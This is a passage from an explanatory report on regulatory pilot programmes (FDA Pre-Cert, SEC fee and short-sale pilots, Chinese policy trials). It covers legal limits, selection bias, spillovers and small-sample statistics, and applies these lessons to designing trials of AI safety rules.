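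The pilot produced few cases, partly because of the legal route the FDA had chosen. To work within existing law, the FDA planned in 2019 to use the De Novo process, which is for new types of low-risk to moderate-risk device. Few of the nine companies' products were suitable. Authorising a device this way also creates a category with its own rules, which apply to every later device of the same type. Conditions written for a volunteer would therefore have applied to competitors that had not joined the pilot. The FDA also could not make the volunteers provide more information than was already legally required.

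Critics had raised the legal problem early. Citeline's *US FDA's Software Pre-Cert Program* reports that at least one medical technology group wanted the FDA to get approval from Congress before launching the full programme. Three Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren, Patty Murray and Tina Smith, wrote to the agency in 2018 and 2019 with questions about safety and legal authority. The working model was also criticized as incomplete. Thompson (2019), a device lawyer, said in the commentary *How many companies stand to benefit from the FDA Pre-Cert program* that version 1.0 should have been called version 0.7 because about 30 percent of the proposal was missing.

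The FDA took a long time, five years, to find that it lacked a legal power it needed, although it had listed this as one of the questions the pilot should answer. The pilot did at least end cleanly, because every product had gone through ordinary review and no company had an exemption to lose, unlike the American slaughterhouses that had invested in faster lines. Silverman, who formerly led the FDA's compliance work on devices, argues in *Digital Health Precertification* that the idea deserves another try with more support from Congress.

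In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA a narrower power. The agency can approve a plan for future changes to a device, and the company can then make those changes without a new application. This speeds up software updates, but the FDA still judges each product. In December 2025 the agency announced another pilot, TEMPO, which, unlike precertification, offers companies an exemption during the trial. The FDA may choose not to enforce some requirements, including premarket review, while selected makers of digital health devices collect data on how patients fare.

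### The experiment the SEC could not run

The FDA worked with volunteers, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, tried to make companies take part in an experiment. A federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, stopped it in *New York Stock Exchange LLC v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2020), an important ruling on when a federal agency may impose a rule in order to learn from it.

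The experiment was about stock exchange fees. On many exchanges, a broker who accepts an existing offer to buy or sell pays a fee, and the exchange uses most of it to pay a rebate to the broker who posted the offer. The SEC has capped the fee since 2005, initially at $0.0030 a share because that matched business practice at the time. Under that cap, an exchange could charge one broker $3.00 on a 1,000-share trade, pay the other $2.80 and keep $0.20.

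Brokers usually keep the rebates, so critics suspected them of sending orders to the exchange that paid the most rather than the one that gave customers the best result. Defenders replied that rebates encourage brokers to post better prices, which helps everyone. The SEC didn't take a side, and in December 2018 it adopted a pilot to collect evidence.

| Group | Stocks | Maximum fee per share | Rebates |
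|---|---|---|---|
| Lower fee | 730 | $0.0010 | Allowed |
| No rebates | 730 | $0.0030 | Banned |
| Control | All others | $0.0030 | Allowed |

The SEC would assign stocks to the test groups at random and collect data for six months before and after the trial. The rules would lapse after one year unless the SEC extended them for a second. This was a better experiment than any of the pilots at slaughterhouses, reactors or AI companies, because it combined random selection, a control group, compulsory participation and an end date. Its main weakness was that it left out off-exchange venues, which handled about a third of trading and which the SEC had considered including.

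The exchanges sued, and in June 2020 the court struck down the whole pilot. It distinguished a trial run of a new regulation from what it called a "one-off" regulation, which imposes costs only to find out whether there is a problem. The SEC had not identified any fault in the existing rules or proposed a remedy. It had said that the pilot's success would depend on whether the shock to the market was large enough to produce measurable responses. The court answered that rules "are not adopted in search of regulatory problems to solve".

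The burden on the exchanges also mattered. The SEC conceded that the pilot might make trading worse or more expensive, and said it could not predict how the pilot would affect competition. The law forbids the SEC to burden competition unless doing so is necessary or appropriate for the law's purposes. According to the court, the SEC had never before imposed such a rule without authority from Congress. Congress had called for the study behind an earlier pilot on the minimum price steps for stocks, and the SEC's short-selling pilot had lifted a restriction instead of adding one.

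The ruling makes experiments hardest to justify for agencies that don't know whether a practice is harmful, even though they have the most to learn from them. If the SEC had declared that rebates hurt investors and proposed to ban them, starting with 730 stocks, it could have run much the same test with a better chance of winning in court. But taking a position first may also bias the agency, since officials who have publicly called a rule necessary have a reason to interpret the results in its favour.

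Still, the judges had a reasonable concern. Companies in a test group bear costs that their competitors may escape. If wanting to learn something were enough to justify those costs, an agency could impose almost any burden by calling it temporary.

One of the three judges, Cornelia Pillard, wrote separately and took a more generous view, but she still required the agency to have a hypothesis. According to Sherry (2020), she thought the SEC may run experimental pilots without specific permission from Congress, but had to do more to explain why there was a problem and how the rule would help.

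In September 2024, the SEC lowered the maximum fee to $0.0010 for most stocks without first running a pilot. The court that had stopped it from testing this limit on 730 stocks upheld the change in October 2025.

### What a lawful trial would need

The table compares the SEC's pilot with a design that would be more likely to survive a challenge.

| | The SEC's pilot | A safer design |
|---|---|---|
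| Legal power | A general power to make rules | A law that allows the trial, or clearly allows the rule on trial |
| Problem | None identified | A specific harm under the current rules |
| Purpose | To shock the market and collect data | To try out a rule the agency may adopt |
| Costs | Effects on competition "unable to determine" in advance | A best estimate, with reasons |
| Coverage | Exchanges but not rival venues | A reason for treating companies differently |

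The court based its decision mainly on the points in the first three rows. It did not decide whether the SEC had analysed the costs properly, but it cited earlier cases that require the agency to estimate them even when the estimate is uncertain. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws, so an agency's general powers are now a weaker legal basis for an experiment than they were in 2020.

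A federal agency that wanted to know whether AI developers should report safety incidents within 72 hours or 15 days would repeat the SEC's mistake if it assigned developers to the two deadlines at random just to see what happened. It would do better to document cases in which a late report left other developers exposed to the same flaw, propose the 72-hour limit as the remedy, and explain why it was starting with half the companies. It would still need a law giving it authority over incident reports.

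Congress could provide that power in a federal AI law that lets the agency set different temporary rules for different developers and require data from all of them, including those in the control group. The law should also exempt the trial from the paperwork rule. Otherwise, the agency might choose nine developers for the same reason the FDA chose nine companies. The law should specify whether the agency can make a successful rule permanent or must return to Congress. If it must return, even a successful trial could end as the FDA's did, with a report recommending new legislation.

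An agency without this power can still do a shadow run on past incidents. This puts no new duty on anyone, so the objection to the SEC's pilot would not apply. But the agency would need detailed records, and companies could withhold any that the law did not already require them to provide.

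## Selection, small samples and the cost of waiting

China's central government can assign regions to policy trials, so it does not face the legal obstacle that stopped the SEC's experiment with stock exchange fees. It has run hundreds of trials since 1980, enough for researchers to look for patterns across them.

### How China chose its test sites

Wang and Yang (2021), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, used 19,812 government documents to identify 633 policy experiments that central ministries and commissions started between 1980 and 2020. A ministry typically tries a policy in a few provinces, cities or counties, often adds more in later rounds, and then decides whether to extend it nationwide. The average experiment lasted a little over two years, and about 54 percent of the experiments became national policy. The rest mostly stopped spreading, and ministries explicitly cancelled few.

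The government's planning commission says that test sites should be "fairly representative". Wang and Yang checked this using data from the year before each experiment, comparing economic output per person at the test sites with output per person elsewhere. The test sites were richer in 80.7 percent of the experiments, compared with the roughly 50 percent expected if selection were neutral.

Starting in a richer place can make sense for a complicated policy, because officials there may be better at carrying it out. But the simpler experiments were slightly more skewed toward richer places than the complicated ones. The skew was also larger when the government had not set a timetable for national rollout in advance, which is when it presumably had the most to learn.

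Career incentives explain part of the pattern. Local leaders who took part in a successful trial were about 22 percent more likely to be promoted, while a failed trial brought no such benefit. Leaders with better career prospects joined more trials. Ministers also favoured provinces where they had worked. Once they took office, their ministries sent those provinces about 29 percent more experiments. Wang and Yang attribute nearly half of the skew to misaligned incentives of this kind.

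Test sites were more representative when the central government assigned them than when local governments could volunteer. Trials of AI safety procedures, which have mostly relied on volunteers, probably have the same bias.

### Effort that did not last

During an experiment, local governments spent about 5 percent more on the policy area under trial, and the increase was larger where the leader had stronger career incentives. When a policy went national, places that had not taken part in the trial did not raise their spending in the same way. The trials had therefore measured the combined effect of the policy and the extra money and attention.

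The central government did not fully correct for this, or even for luck. A county's income from land sales can jump because of interest rates and local terrain, which are unrelated to whether a policy works. Yet if a test county's land income doubled for these reasons, the policy being tested was 2.9 percentage points more likely to be adopted nationally.

After national rollout, the policies' effect on local economic growth was 74 percent smaller than at the test sites. Places that resembled the test sites benefited more, so the policies tended to favour richer regions.

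Some of this drop would probably have happened even with representative sites and ordinary effort. Ministries extend the policies whose trials look best, and some trials look good by chance. The 74 percent therefore reflects more than bias in the choice of sites, but it is still a reason for caution when choosing a national rule from a set of promising pilots.

A reform of county finances shows how a wider sample can change the answer. It let provinces deal directly with counties instead of going through prefectures. The first counties to take part were much richer than the rest, but by 2007 the newer ones were poorer. Richer counties gained from the reform, while poorer counties fell behind. Wang and Yang estimate that the gains and losses from a national rollout would have roughly cancelled out. The experiment ended in 2015, after more than 1,100 counties had taken part, and the reform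 did not go national. If officials had judged it after two years, they would have seen mainly the counties that gained.

Wang and Yang did not compare experimenting with adopting policies untested, so their results do not support skipping trials. In a follow-up, Luo, Wang and Yang (2025) estimated that the costs of centralizing policymaking in China had far outweighed the benefits, partly because centrally designed industrial policies suited local conditions poorly. Even a skewed trial can reveal things that officials in the capital do not know.

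An AI company could distort a trial in the same way by assigning its best people to it. Suppose Heron's company uses six senior testers during a pilot and two junior ones afterwards. The pilot would then be weak evidence of how often the procedure misses a dangerous model in ordinary use. Organisers could at least record who did the work and for how many hours, and check again a year later.

### Every third stock

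The SEC prevented this kind of selection in an earlier pilot, on short selling. A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back more cheaply. Since 1938, an "uptick" rule had broadly barred short sales of listed stocks while the price was falling, to keep short sellers from driving it down further. The SEC wanted to know whether such restrictions were still useful.

Officials sorted the stocks in the Russell 3000, a broad index of American companies, by exchange and then by trading volume. They picked every third stock, starting with the second. The SEC's *Economic Analysis of the Short Sale Price Restrictions* (2007) reports that the chosen stocks and the others were statistically similar before the trial. In May 2005 the SEC suspended the short-sale price restrictions for the chosen stocks and kept them for the rest. At its request, the exchanges published data on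 short sales, which outside researchers used in their own studies.

The SEC's economists found that the restrictions reduced short selling as a share of trading. They also found some evidence that the restrictions dampened price swings within a day, but on average there was no effect on daily volatility. They found no sign that removing the restrictions made it easier to manipulate prices downwards. The temporary rule behind the pilot was due to expire in August 2007, so the commissioners had to decide by then whether to act on the results, extend the trial or go back to the old system. In July they abolished the restrictions for all stocks.

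But the pilot had taken place in fairly calm markets. According to the SEC's *Regulation SHO and Rule 10a-1* (2007), the New York Stock Exchange supported the repeal but warned that the pilot had included no unusually rapid and large market decline, so nobody could measure what unrestricted short selling would do in one. It wanted exchanges to be free to propose restrictions for such periods. Another commenter suggested a safeguard that would start after a 10 percent fall. The SEC rejected both ideas because it wanted simple, uniform rules, though it noted that it had emergency powers.

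The SEC's economists had also said that manipulators might be on "good behavior" while they knew the SEC was watching. The SEC replied that it would monitor trading closely after the repeal.

The financial crisis came the next year. In February 2010 the commissioners voted 3–2 to bring back a limited restriction. According to the Cato Institute, the rule applies when a stock falls 10 percent from the previous day's close. Short sellers may then sell only above the best current bid through the end of the next trading day. WilmerHale's *The Return of a Short Sale Price Test*, a law firm's account of the vote, notes the objection that another pilot would have been more reasonable.

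This reversal does not show that the repeal made the crisis worse. The pilot produced good evidence about ordinary trading, and the SEC applied it to all conditions. Neutral assignment makes two groups alike, but both are tested only under the conditions of the same two years. If nobody seriously tries to misuse an AI model during a trial of safeguards, even a perfect comparison group will not show how the safeguards perform under attack.

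### When the comparison group changes too

Another problem with the pilot was that it affected stocks outside it. In *Potential pilot problems*, Boehmer, Jones and Zhang (2019) measured how aggressively short sellers traded. A trader who wants to sell immediately usually has to accept a slightly worse price than one who is willing to wait. The table gives the change in what short sellers paid to sell immediately, in hundredths of a percent of the share price, over the 20 trading days after each event.

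| Event | Pilot stocks | Other stocks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2005: rule suspended for pilot stocks only | +1.9 | −1.6 | 3.5 |
| July 2007: rule abolished for the other stocks too | +1.1 | +3.8 | 2.7 |

A simple comparison of the pilot stocks with the others gives an effect of 3.5 in 2005, but short sellers became only 1.9 more aggressive in the pilot stocks. The rest of the effect comes from short sellers becoming less aggressive in the other stocks, probably because they moved from restricted stocks to unrestricted ones. In 2007 short selling in the pilot stocks became more aggressive even though the rules for them did not change. Boehmer and colleagues think this was because traders could now sell whole lists of stocks at once. A simple comparison therefore understated the effect of the full repeal by 29 percent. Market conditions may explain part of the 2007 spillover to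 the pilot stocks, which shrinks from 1.1 to 0.8 when the calculation allows for them.

AI users can also switch developers. Suppose a regulator requires half of all developers to adopt stricter misuse filters. Serious misuse falls by ten cases at those companies and rises by eight at the others because people whose requests were blocked switch to them. Comparing the two groups would suggest an improvement of 18 cases, when the total has fallen by only two.

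The Financial Economists Roundtable, a group of senior academics, adds in its *Statement on Evidence-Based Regulation and the Limits of Pilot Studies* (2019) that companies may not adapt to a rule they expect to be temporary, especially if adapting is expensive. An AI developer, for example, might borrow staff for a year instead of rebuilding its testing system. The Roundtable also warns that regulators sometimes start pilots to delay a policy they oppose. It recommends that regulators publish their analysis plans in advance and explain how the possible results would affect the decision.

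It also argues that regulators often overlook cheaper evidence. The SEC spent two years testing the effect of pricing some stocks in steps of five cents instead of one. But five cents on a $50 stock is economically similar to one cent on a $10 stock, so researchers could have estimated much of the effect from existing trading records.

### What a clean record can prove

Even a representative trial may be too small. If a safety procedure misses a fraction *p* of dangerous models, the chance that it will catch all of *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly rule out any miss rate that would give this result less than a 5 percent chance. The highest rate they cannot rule out, called the 95 percent upper bound, is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

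| Dangerous cases, all caught | Upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53 percent |
| 9 | 28 percent |
| 30 | 9.5 percent |
| 300 | 1 percent |

METR's spring pilot had four companies, and the FDA's precertification pilot had nine. Even if each company had supplied one dangerous case and the procedure had caught them all, it could still miss up to half of all dangerous cases in METR's pilot, or up to a quarter in the FDA's. The true rates could be much lower, but the trials would be too small to establish that.

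Only dangerous cases count towards *n*, because a procedure can't miss a danger in a harmless model. If a trial covers 30 models and only three are dangerous, catching all three gives an upper bound of 63 percent on the miss rate. With 30 dangerous cases, a single miss raises the bound from 9.5 to about 15 percent.

No regulator will find 300 dangerous frontier models to test, so organisers need other sources of cases. They can run the draft procedure on past models whose behaviour is now well known, as the nuclear regulator did in five days with old plant records. This is quick, but the people who wrote the procedure probably had the same incidents in mind, and past models are weaker than the ones it will be used to assess.

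Organisers can also plant cases by giving a model a dangerous ability, or training it to hide one, and seeing whether testers who haven't been told find it. Because the organisers know what they planted, they can count misses directly. However, they can plant only problems they have already imagined.

A shadow run adds each new model as it arrives, under real testing conditions, but the organisers may not learn for years which verdicts were wrong.

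The formula assumes that the cases are independent, which is rarely true for these methods. Successive models from one company share data and training methods, and the same testers may repeat a mistake. Suppose the organisers plant 300 cases using ten techniques for hiding an ability. If a procedure that detects one example of a technique always detects the other 29, they have only ten independent cases, and the upper bound is 26 percent instead of 1 percent. A hundred cases using a hundred unrelated techniques would give a bound of about 3 percent.

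### A five-year comparison

Collecting more cases takes time, and people may be unprotected meanwhile. The following example compares three ways to introduce a rule over five years, using invented numbers. The units could be millions of dollars of harm and wasted effort.

The draft rule has a 50 percent chance of being defective. Annual losses are 10 under a defective rule, zero under a sound rule and 12 with no rule. One year of trial or real use has a 60 percent chance of revealing a defect if the rule has one. If a pilot reveals a defect, officials always correct it before the rule takes effect. The pilot is too small to protect anyone outside it, so losses in its first year are the same as with no rule.

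The forced review would take place a year after the rule became binding. The chance that officials then correct a defect found in the first year is *r*.

| Choice | Year 1 | Years 2 to 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding now, with no review | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| One-year pilot, then binding | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Binding now, with a forced review | 5 | 20 − 12*r* | 25 − 12*r* |

A rule that binds now has a 50 percent chance of costing 10 a year, so its average cost is 5 a year. After a pilot, the chance of an undetected defect is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 percent, so the average cost falls to 2 a year, or 8 over four years. Compared with binding immediately, the pilot costs 7 more in the first year and saves 12 later.

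The forced review avoids the extra 7 but gets the later saving of 12 only if officials act on what they learn. It has a lower total than the pilot if *r*, the share of revealed defects that officials correct, is greater than 0.42. The pilot's total is 20, while the forced review's is 16 if officials correct three in four defects and 22 if they correct one in four.

These results depend on how much harm occurs without a rule. If that harm were only 4 a year, the pilot's total would be 12, lower than the 13 for even a review that always led to a correction. Waiting makes sense when the danger is still small, but it allows some harm, and a longer pilot is not always better. With the original numbers, a second pilot year would raise the total from 20 to 26.4, because the extra year without a rule would do more harm than the remaining defects.

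### Evidence that expires

The pilot's advantage also depends on finding defects that still matter when it ends. If the chance of detection falls from 60 to 30 percent, the pilot's total rises to 26, which is worse than making the rule binding immediately with no review. The two options break even at a detection rate of 35 percent.

AI models change so quickly that some of a pilot's findings may be out of date before it ends. Anthropic already had stronger models by the time its wet-lab trial ended. A one-year pilot that began with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 would still have been running in November, when the company's newest model was Claude Mythos 5.2. Findings about who reports to whom would probably still apply, but findings about a test score or a filter might not. A regulator could therefore reasonably spend a year testing an escalation path and only a few weeks testing a numerical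 threshold.

A pilot with volunteers may also reveal fewer defects than a binding rule, because the rule applies to reluctant companies too. If a year of real use had an 80 percent chance of revealing a defect and the pilot's chance stayed at 60 percent, the forced review would be the better option whenever *r* was greater than 0.31.

Rapid change also weakens the case for a single review. In the example, the rule has an 80 percent chance of being sound after a pilot. If a quarter of sound rules became outdated each year, that chance would fall to 45 percent after two years. Yearly reviews would then be more useful than one very thorough review at the start.

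### The value of being able to change course

In economics, a real option is the ability to revise or abandon a decision after learning more. Spitzer and Talley (2014), in *On Experimentation and Real Options in Financial Regulation*, apply this idea to rules that an agency adopts provisionally and can later withdraw. They argue that the agency should be allowed to count what it will learn as a benefit when it justifies the rule.

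Spitzer and Talley modeled regulators and the judges who review them, and found no principled reason to dismiss this benefit. But they concluded that regulators are plausibly too eager to experiment and judges too resistant. Six years later, a court struck down the SEC's fee pilot.

In the five-year example, the option to revise the rule is worth 12*r*, which ranges from nothing if officials never use it to 12 if they always do. An agency that counts the full 12 when it justifies a provisional rule assumes that it will later be willing to admit a mistake and able to correct it.

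The record on that is mixed. European governments replaced their trial carbon caps on schedule, but the US Department of Agriculture has twice extended its "time-limited" waivers for faster hog lines. Much depends on what happens if nobody acts. California's compute threshold stays in place if legislators ignore the yearly advice on it, whereas they would have to make a decision if it expired by default.

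A lapse clause is also risky, because a divided legislature may let a good rule expire. If the clause raises *r* from 0.3 to 0.9 in the five-year example, it reduces the loss by 7.2 when legislators reach a decision. If they reach none, four years without a rule bring a loss of 48, compared with about 9 under the reviewed rule. The clause is worthwhile only if the chance of deadlock is below about 19 percent.

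Legislators could reduce that risk by writing the fallback in advance. An AI law might keep the reporting duty in force but lower its compute threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations if there is no new decision by the deadline. The public would keep some protection during a deadlock, and companies newly covered by the lower threshold would have a reason to produce evidence before the deadline.
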